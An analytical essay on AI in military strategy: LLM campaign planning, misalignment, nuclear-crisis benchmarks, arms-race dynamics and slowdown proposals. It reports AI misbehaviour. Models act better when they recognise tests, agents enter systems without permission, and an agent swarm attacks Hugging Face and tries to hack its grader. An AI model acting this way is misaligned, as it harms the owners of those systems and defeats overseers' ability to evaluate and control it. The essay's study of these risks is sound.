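Suppose a rival surrounds an island with warships and turns back every cargo vessel. The island's main ally must decide whether to send a convoy with a naval escort. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the aim is clear. Their categories apply to the ally's work as follows.

| Task | What AI would predict | What people have to choose | What the categories imply |
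|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling relief supplies | How fast the island uses food and fuel | Little, once they agree who gets supplies first | Automate it |
| Firing on ships that approach the convoy | Whether a ship is hostile, often from poor data | Little, if the rules are clear | Automation is possible but dangerous |
| Reading intercepted messages and satellite images | What the rival's ships are doing | Which questions matter most | People and machines work together |
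| Deciding whether to send the convoy | Whether the rival would open fire, from very few past cases | How much risk of war the island is worth | People decide |

The last row contains both a prediction and a choice of aim, and a simple case shows how they interact. In this case, the island surrenders if no convoy comes, and a convoy ends the blockade unless the rival fires on it and starts a war. If the ally considers war five times as bad as losing the island, it should send the convoy when the chance of war is below 20%. If it considers war 20 times as bad, the limit is 5%.

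Suppose analysts put the chance of war somewhere between 6% and 30%, and a better model correctly narrows this to 10%. The government with the 20% limit can now send the convoy with more confidence. The new estimate doesn't change the decision for the government with the 5% limit, since even 6% was too high. A government that has never compared the two outcomes can't use the figure.

A larger model would be most useful in the rows with plentiful data, and less useful for predicting whether the rival would fire. Even where data are plentiful, the rival can make them less useful by changing tactics. If the ally's model detects blockades from the presence of warships, the rival can send coastguard vessels instead and call each stop a customs inspection. The ally must then decide whether this is still a blockade. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect rivals to attack data and judgement directly, for example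 by planting false reports or by dividing an alliance over what is worth fighting for.

Their argument predates today's language models, which can also describe what the ally would lose with each choice and so help a leader judge well. But if the ally lets the model decide how bad a war would be, it has adopted the values of the model or its developer, perhaps without noticing.

### Plans that hide a choice

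Military staffs have already run into this problem. Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, used language models for real campaign planning, mostly Claude Sonnet on classified networks. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) writes that the models quickly produced orderly plans with balanced objectives and long lists of tasks. He has seen staffs treat such a plan as if it were a decision.

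In the blockade, a plan of this kind might promise to reopen the sea route, hold the alliance together and avoid war, with sensible tasks listed under each goal. It might leave out which goal to give up if the rival fires on the first ship. When planners wrote everything themselves, drafting took so long that they were likely to argue about such conflicts along the way. With AI, a plan can look ready for the commander before anyone has discussed them.

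The same speed became useful when the planners asked for many drafts and studied how each one failed. US Forces Japan has to keep troops ready, manage an alliance and carry out diplomatic policy, and it answers to different authorities for each. Every draft organised this work around one main purpose and failed at a different point, usually because it made one role serve another. The planners concluded that no single purpose would fit and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities.

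Denzel's article is one participant's account, without measurements or a comparison group, but it shows that the benefit depended on how the staff used the model. The staff saw the difficult choice when it compared several flawed plans, not when it asked for one finished plan. Denzel doubts that better data or prompts would make a single plan reveal that choice, because a commander's priorities aren't in the data. He wants staffs to show commanders where each AI plan fails as well as what it recommends, which he says takes time. A headquarters that adopts AI mainly to decide faster is likely to skip this step.

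### When a system has learned the wrong aim

Even after leaders have chosen an aim, an AI system may pursue a different one. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI in national security, distinguishes this fault, called misalignment, from ordinary unreliability. Greater capability usually makes an unreliable system better, but it may make a misaligned system more effective at pursuing the wrong aim.

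Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right end anyway. It had learned to go right, which had always earned the same reward as finding the coin. A military system could make a similar mistake if winning battles also won the war in all its training exercises. In a real crisis, it might keep recommending attacks that win battles but make nuclear war more likely.

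Testing won't reveal the fault if the wrong aim produces the same behaviour as the right one in every test. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

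CNAS concedes that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in actual use, and that some developers have released more capable models that misbehave less. Scaling therefore doesn't inevitably make alignment worse. But aligning models for military work is hard, because developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while armed forces need systems that will keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help use force, but only when authorised.

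### How models behave in simulated crises

In the best-known early experiment, in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, act as the leaders of rival countries. Over 14 simulated days, the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All of them escalated at first, and according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, none de-escalated during a simulation. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, and nuclear attacks were rare. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that changes to the scenario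 considerably affected the models' answers.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones are also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high or low values of five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. The average answer was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Every model's average fell.

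The sentence also changed which factor affected the answers most. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect in 12 when it was included. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall. A defence ministry that tells a model it is running a safety test may therefore learn little about the advice it will get afterwards.

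The largest of these experiments covers nuclear policy. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and put each version of a question to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but chose to threaten their use 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

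The models often gave different answers to the same question. On escalation questions, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this inconsistency comes from running the models at temperature 1, and a ministry could get more consistent answers with a lower setting. But more consistent answers aren't necessarily better. Google's Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

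Answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. This gap may reflect governments' different nuclear policies rather than bias. When the models advised China, for instance, a quarter of the answers the researchers reviewed mentioned China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Differences in advice between languages are harder to justify. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

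Payne (2026) got a much more alarming result in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

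Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. An average game lasted about 16 turns, in which the two players made about 31 choices in total. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, almost half the games would include one. Differences in study design probably explain much of the remaining gap. Payne's models were playing to win, and they could escalate step by step in response to each other. Three of Payne's games ended in all-out nuclear war, but in two of them a rule that simulated accidents had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level.

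The most direct evidence on strategic clarity in Payne's experiment comes from the models' predictions of each other's moves. These were fairly accurate in games with no time limit, where GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75% of the time against opponents that had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs might conceal a real strike, but it predicted only a threat just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. People also identify dangers and then leave them out of their forecasts, a resemblance Payne notes.

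These simulations can show that advice changes with a deadline, a country's name or a single extra sentence, which officials who rely on it need to know. They can't show whether the advice is worse than a human staff's, because neither the tournament nor the two 2026 experiments on decisions about war had a human comparison group. Jensen and colleagues want future studies to give experts the same scenarios. The experiments also don't vary model size while holding everything else constant, so they don't show whether scaling helps.

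In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) explain why better tests are hard to build. Governments hide their preferences, nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision, and a leader may want security, legitimacy and re-election at once. They screened 79,954 papers and identified only 12 that evaluate AI for foreign policy. They propose testing small parts of the work separately and having people put the parts together. In the blockade, a ministry could test a model's estimates of the island's fuel supply even though it couldn't test the model's advice on whether to risk war.

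### What happened when a warning system rewarded alarm

The Soviet Union's RYAN programme offers a historical test of biased reporting. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began looking for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. They named the programme after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published some of Moscow's instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. The KGB told its officers to watch government buildings, the movements of officials and the price paid to blood donors, although Britain didn't pay its donors.

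According to Gordievsky, Moscow had asked for signs of an attack, so officers in London sent alarming reports they didn't believe. Moscow took the reports as grounds for concern and asked for more. More reports couldn't correct the error, because they all began from the same assumption.

According to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, RYAN also used a computer model that combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of data to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. By 1984 the result had fallen to 45%, and the KGB considered anything below 40% dangerous. Such a number depends as much as an officer's report does on what people chose to count and how heavily they weighted it, even though it looks more objective.

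Historians disagree about how much harm this did. The advisory board thought Soviet leaders might have genuinely feared an attack in November 1983, when NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. In a 2020 article that drew on archives from the Soviet Union's former allies, Simon Miles argues that Soviet commanders knew it was an exercise and that there was no serious war scare. East German files suggest that RYAN was still taking shape at the time, since the KGB's catalogue of 292 warning signs dates from a year later. RYAN is therefore good evidence that a warning system can encourage bad reports, but the case that RYAN nearly caused a war is weak.

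A language model could have made the problem worse or better. If the KGB had asked it to summarise reports from 50 cities, it might have treated them as 50 independent sources that agreed. It might have detected that every officer was answering the same leading questions, but only if someone in Moscow had been willing to give it Moscow's instructions as well and ask what was wrong with the reports.

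### Are democracies exempt?

*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace, argues that AI could do particular harm to autocracies. A ruler who censors the press and holds no free elections has trouble finding out what people think. Machine learning can estimate public opinion without the risk of an open debate, but it relies on data that censorship and fear have already shaped. The ruler then acts on a confident answer that agrees with official beliefs, and people who disagree have even more reason to stay silent, which distorts the next round of data.

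*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical model of dictatorship, describes a similar spiral that doesn't involve AI. Repression gives a dictator more to lose by falling from power, so the dictator prefers loyal advisers to competent ones and makes more mistakes as a result. Replacing advisers with AI may not fix this, because officials with careers to protect would still choose its data and decide which answers to pass on.

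Farrell and colleagues write that machine learning can spread disinformation in democracies too, and turn prejudice in their data into confident false statements. The difference, in their view, is that people in a democracy can see some of this bias, protest and get it corrected.

That protection works slowly, and it is weakest for secret intelligence. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States wrongly concluded that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball, whose information filled almost 100 intelligence reports. In 2005 a presidential commission published a severe account of the failure, which a Soviet commission would hardly have done, but by then American troops had been in Iraq for two years. Elections and inquiries can improve later decisions, but they are too slow to correct a false belief during a week-long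 crisis.

Democratic leaders may also use chatbots that agree with them too readily. Marcus, in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, describes a Princeton study that found flattering AI can make people more certain while keeping them from better ideas. Free elections don't prevent this, although an adviser willing to disagree might. Democracies therefore have a larger advantage in correcting errors than in avoiding them.

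### Where AI has measurably helped

Human planners also make plenty of mistakes. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. The AI tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, although Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of their plans wouldn't have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the next experiment, the best AI system took less than a minute and 97% of its plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable.

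The comparison somewhat favours the machines because it sets the best AI system against typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) also contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests in which planning software made subtle errors. Still, the gain is large and includes quality as well as speed. The test used problems with a clear aim, such as how to hit certain targets with certain aircraft, and did not assess whether hitting those targets would help to win a war.

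AI has also greatly reduced the labour needed to choose targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an American corps in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In this year's war against Iran, the US military reportedly used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped it strike thousands of targets. Commanders who can strike so many more targets have a greater need to know what the strikes should achieve.

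Forecasting comes closer to strategy. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 scored 0.117. A version of Grok tested a year later scored 0.102, still 0.017 behind superforecasters. By 2026, the best AI systems had probably caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

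But many of the test's questions are more like sports or weather forecasts than questions about a crisis. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives the example of whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to doubt AI, but its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the institute's own report. Many forecasters told the institute that AI does well when there are plenty of numbers and struggles with geopolitical questions, where data are sparse. The human scores also date from 2024, while AI systems have had many attempts since. The result is strong evidence that AI can match excellent forecasters on measurable questions, but weaker evidence that it can predict events in a crisis, such as whether a rival would fire on a convoy.

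A good forecast helps only if people know when to trust it. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less likely to rely too heavily on the algorithm than members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries were. Training may be the reason, though the study can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and identifying a target has a right answer, unlike most of a general's decisions.

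Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate. A more capable system can therefore lead to slightly worse decisions if people check it less carefully. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and officers catch half of its mistakes, so errors get through in 5% of cases. If a better model is wrong in 6% of cases, but officers have come to trust it and catch only a tenth of its mistakes, errors get through in 5.4% of cases.

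Distrusting a system can be just as harmful. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

AI may help strategy most when it makes people's assumptions easier to check. An analyst in 2002 with an AI model could have asked it how many independent sources the reports on Iraqi weapons relied on. If the reports identified their sources clearly enough, the model could have traced almost 100 of them to one man within minutes, and the analyst could have confirmed this by reading a few. A faster model would have helped with that search, but not if the analyst had asked only for a summary of what the reports agreed on.

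## If a rival scales without regard to quality, should a country match its pace?

A careless rival may gain something from its speed, but that doesn't mean other countries should copy it. Matching its pace has drawbacks, and there may be ways to reduce the rival's gains that have fewer. Hegseth's memorandum, which ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment, goes straight from the danger of falling behind to the need for haste.

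### When matching pays

The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. Suppose a rival is about to scale as fast as it can, with poor data and little testing, and a government must decide whether to do the same. The decision depends on four quantities, all measured in the same units except p, which is a fraction.

- a is the value of a lead in AI.
- p is the share of that value that survives poor quality.
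- c is what the country's own haste would cost it, for example when officials act on wrong answers.
- s is the added risk of an accident that harms everyone, such as AI agents that escape and attack computers around the world.

If the rival races alone, it gets a lead worth p·a and the country loses the same amount. Matching prevents that loss but brings a loss of c + s, so the country is better off matching only if p·a is greater than c + s.

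Let a = 10, c = 3 and s = 1, so that matching costs 4. If p is 0.8, the rival's lead would be worth 8, and the country gains 4 by matching. If p is 0.3, the rival would still get a lead, but it would be worth only 3, so the country loses 1 by matching. The country breaks even at p = 0.4.

The same numbers give the country's result for every combination of choices, if the rival faces the same costs and each country that races adds its own accident risk.

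| Who races | Country's result if p = 0.8 | Country's result if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the country | +4 | −1 |
| Only the rival | −9 | −4 |
| Both | −5 | −5 |

Whatever the rival does, the country does better by taking care when p is 0.3 and by racing when p is 0.8. But the rival faces the same choice, so when p is 0.8 both race and end up at −5, although they could have had 0 by agreeing not to. Matching a rival's pace can therefore be a country's best reply and still leave both countries worse off.

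A country can also respond without matching its rival's pace. Suppose tighter chip controls and better protection against theft cost 1 and halve the value of the rival's lead. If p is 0.3, these measures leave the country 0.5 better off than doing nothing, while matching leaves it 1 worse off. If p is 0.8, they leave it 3 better off, and matching leaves it 4 better off. But if the accident risk s were 3 instead of 1 at that same p, matching would leave it only 2 better off, and these measures would be the better choice.

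Supporters of speed think a is very large and p is high, because they believe rough systems are good enough for most purposes. Opponents think p is lower and that c and s are higher, and some doubt that a lead lasts long enough for a to be large. The evidence suggests that p depends on the task, and is high for finding software flaws but low for judging a rival's intentions. A government could sensibly match a rival's pace in cyber operations without matching it in intelligence analysis.

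A country that expects AI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage has reason to match its rival almost regardless of quality. If a is 100, matching is worthwhile even when p is only 0.05. But AI that powerful could also cause much worse accidents, so it is inconsistent to raise a without raising s. Bauschard finds this inconsistency in the writing of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese state.

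Accidents have already happened. Parrack lists some of the places that OpenAI's agents got into without permission this year. They took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and entered a non-public statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The harm was small, but it fell on allies that had no say in how fast OpenAI worked.

### Does racing make rivals clearer to each other?

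Faster progress would shorten the long, ambiguous period before general AI arrives, a possible benefit that the example leaves out. In the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that this period is the most dangerous time. Governments then know that something powerful is coming, but not how close their rivals are or what they plan to do with it. When a government can't tell whether a rival's new system is for defence or attack, it assumes the worst and builds more of its own, which alarms the rival. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

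Kreps also expects general AI, once it exists, to help leaders understand each other. Two governments could run a planned blockade through similar simulations and see how the other side would probably interpret it. Kreps thinks the uniformity that critics dislike in AI writing and art would be useful here, because rivals who expect the same consequences are less likely to surprise each other.

That depends on which way the shared forecast is wrong. Both governments will hold back if their models overestimate the danger of a blockade, but if the models underestimate it, the governments may end up in a war that neither wanted, each reassured that the other's model gives the same forecast. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so both could easily be wrong in the same direction. Kreps accepts that shared systems could compound flawed assumptions.

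The argument also assumes a moderate level of transparency. Governments and competing companies could see test results, the scale of training and the amount of compute in use, though not the full design of a model. Kreps concedes that China might prefer secrecy and that transparency creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that opens up while its rival stays secret puts itself at a disadvantage.

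The argument depends mostly on this assumption. If rivals can see each other's progress, they can see it whether it is slow or fast. If they can't, scaling faster shortens the period of uncertainty but makes the uncertainty worse on each day of it. Suppose a government's information about a rival is always six months old. The rival's systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as the government thinks if AI capability doubles every year, and four times as capable if it doubles every three months.

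The ambiguous period may not need shortening, either. In 2025, Kreps assumed that full general AI was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote the next chapter, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 has been much closer to Brundage's forecast.

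Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners. In 2025 he found that AI companies were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods might explain part of the change. But if they explained all of it, companies should have been fixing more flaws before release, and OpenAI had just had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. In their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said they might relax their safeguards if other companies did. A company that skips tests also has fewer results to publish, so rushing can leave rivals with less of the evidence that Kreps wants them to share.

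One result could be what Brundage calls a flash war, after the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading sent American share prices plunging within minutes. Two countries' automated defences might respond to each other so quickly that they cause serious harm before anyone understands what is happening. The balance in AI could change within weeks, whereas the nuclear powers, Brundage points out, had years to develop the idea of mutual deterrence and didn't set up a hotline until the Cuban missile crisis frightened them.

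Visible progress might also frighten a rival rather than calm it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Even if Fearon is right that no AI could make a nuclear first strike safe, a government that believes its rival will soon be able to launch one safely might attack to prevent it. Mueller compares a China facing certain defeat in AI to Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse. Bauschard makes a similar point about the size of the lead, which Washington may regard as a safety margin but Beijing may take as a sign that it is running out of time to act.

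Mueller doesn't expect this to lead to a major war. Leaders usually avoid risks they can see, and the harm from a war between great powers is easy to see. He worries more about small attacks, such as sabotage or the killing of a researcher, which a government might think it could hide. Kreps therefore makes a good case for transparency but a much weaker one for speed.

### Would rivals sabotage a country that got too far ahead?

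In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that tried to dominate others through AI would provoke them to sabotage the attempt. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Rivals would have reason to act because the state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use the AI against them. They could start with a covert cyberattack to spoil a training run and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would not make the attempt.

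If this is right, racing for a decisive advantage is largely pointless, because rivals would not let anyone keep it. A country would also have less need to match a rival's bid for dominance, since it could disrupt the bid instead.

The threat only works if rivals can tell when to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency into data centres for this reason, along with clear warnings about what would trigger each level of response. But progress in AI is hard to observe. Kreps notes that much of it consists of private code and data, which can't be counted the way missiles can. Brundage adds that a country can use data centres in other countries, that outsiders can't easily tell what a chip is doing, and that better methods get more out of the same chips, so counting chips reveals only part of a country's progress. The models that found this month's cryptographic weaknesses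 were unreleased, so no foreign government could have tested them.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose 5 of every 100 large training runs are bids for dominance, and a rival's spies recognise 80% of those but also mistake 10% of the ordinary runs for bids. They would raise about 14 alarms, nearly 10 of them false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly be attacking commercial projects, but it might miss a real bid if it waited for certainty.

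Sabotage may also be harder than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest when they refer to its "relative ease". Mueller thinks that crippling the American AI industry by force would take much more than a few small strikes, because the industry is so large. Small, covert attacks are easier to deny but do less damage. He also questions whether a threat to respond in kind would deter a country that is losing. Such a country might accept damage to its own AI industry in return for damage to a stronger one.

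The leading country also faces a trade-off in how heavily it protects its data centres. More protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, and so less tempting, but it gives rivals more reason to fear what the country plans to do with the centres.

### How much speed does deregulation buy?

Some governments try to match their rivals by removing safety rules, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Even if there is an AI race, a question Abiri sets aside, deregulation would make a country safer only if technological leads last, rules slow developers down a lot, and the extra speed adds more to security than the lost oversight takes away. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

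Abiri supports the claim that leads don't last by citing a gap between American and Chinese models that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Because those figures compare test scores, the lag of about six months is better evidence for the same conclusion.

Abiri also argues that good rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, and one review of that research found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Car companies also plan their models years ahead, so a 30-day safety review would matter little to them, but it would use up a sixth of a six-month lead in AI. Safety rules for AI may be worth that delay, but they have to work quickly.

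The case is stronger on security. Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, later to put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually to leave people unable to control the most powerful systems. Most of these dangers belong under s, because they would harm other countries too. National rules can only partly reduce them, because a terrorist who can't get help from an American model can download a Chinese open-weight model instead.

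Abiri's conclusion that "the only way to win this game is not to play" doesn't follow in every case. In the worked example with p = 0.8, a country that stops racing while its rival continues goes from −5 to −9. Both countries have to stop for either to benefit. The better argument for keeping the rules is Abiri's claim that they slow a country down only a little. If that is true, a country can keep them and still compete.

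### Can the leader afford to slow down?

Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies, wants the whole industry to slow down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies keep training models but take longer to align and safeguard them. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

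Under Amodei's plan, companies would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He still wants democracies to stay ahead, and according to Bauschard, he thinks they can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. In November, Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first.

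In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to the November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Slowing down enough to use up that whole lead would gain at most a year, and usually less. Gaining more time would require slowing China down or reaching an agreement with it.

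The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes much the same objection. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which the United States can't get without international cooperation. The group also estimated what Amodei's measures would achieve, including a waiting period before a company can use a new model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90.

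| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume the waiting period stays in force throughout. The delays can be longer than the waiting period, presumably because the wait applies again to each new AI model.

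Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Lifland reports that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. If the estimate is roughly right, the delay does little to reduce the danger from more capable AI, but it shortens the United States' lead by only a few days. Its main value would come from how Anthropic uses the six weeks, such as making its models harder to steal.

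Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks the United States could accept a much larger slowdown. Under this proposal, companies would run AI research below full speed, perhaps with a limit on the compute they use for it, but would still deploy AI as widely as they liked. Parrack argues that America's main advantage over China is its nine-to-one lead in compute, which slower research would not remove.

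An American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival could match the rival's research using a little under 30% of its own compute, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the rival did, it would still have over 40% left. Parrack's estimate of how compute speeds up research implies that it would then work about 1.4 times as fast as the rival.

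Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces. This assumes only one American laboratory matches China's research compute. If four laboratories each matched it separately, the ratio would still be 14. Whether 14 times the compute would produce 14 times the useful work depends on adoption, where the American advantage is least certain.

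A steadier pace might not be slower overall, because a company that avoids setbacks could finish ahead of one that rushes. OpenAI has lost weeks or months this year to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Slower research would also give laboratories time to protect their models from theft, as Parrack points out.

Parrack raises three serious objections to this plan. First, China might pool its compute while American companies keep competing with each other. If three equally large Chinese laboratories merged, the American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and it would do research only about 1.1 times as fast as the merged laboratory. Second, export controls might fail, and the plan depends on the compute lead they protect. Third, the United States might lose its lead by accident, because nobody knows exactly how large it is.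 If officials thought the lead was eight months and slowed down by six, but it was really four, China would be two months ahead before they noticed.

### Does any slowdown help China?

President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown within days, telling journalists that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He did not want to give up the American advantage over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) adds that Trump and his allies consider the warnings exaggerated or self-serving. A British commentator also opposed a slowdown in Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

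The suspicion about motives is reasonable, because a speed limit for the whole industry would protect the companies that are ahead when it begins, and Anthropic is one of them. But the limit could still be good for the country.

If nothing else changes, a leader that slows down will have a smaller lead. But Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, through distillation for example. Suppose half of China's progress came from copying. A six-month American delay would then also delay China by about three months, and the lead would shrink by three months instead of six. It might not shrink at all if American companies used the time to stop their models from being stolen. The critics have a stronger case against a long slowdown, since no amount of security would preserve a six-month lead through a pause of several years that China didn't join.

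A long slowdown therefore needs an agreement, and people who want one disagree about how to get it. Amodei would seek cooperation on safety while keeping the export controls. Lifland would pause AI research first, to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle China's AI to obtain a mutual deal.

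Salib's point is a problem for anyone who wants both an agreement and a permanent American lead. A deal that froze today's nine-to-one ratio in compute would give China a safer world but no chance of catching up. China might accept that if it thought accidents were likely enough, or if it got something else in return, such as more chips. Both sides would also need a way to detect cheating, which is as difficult as detecting a bid for dominance.

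Smaller agreements don't require either side to give up its position. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese government portal instead of an Australian one, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. With a hotline, Washington could have quickly explained what had happened, though Beijing would still have had to decide whether to believe it.
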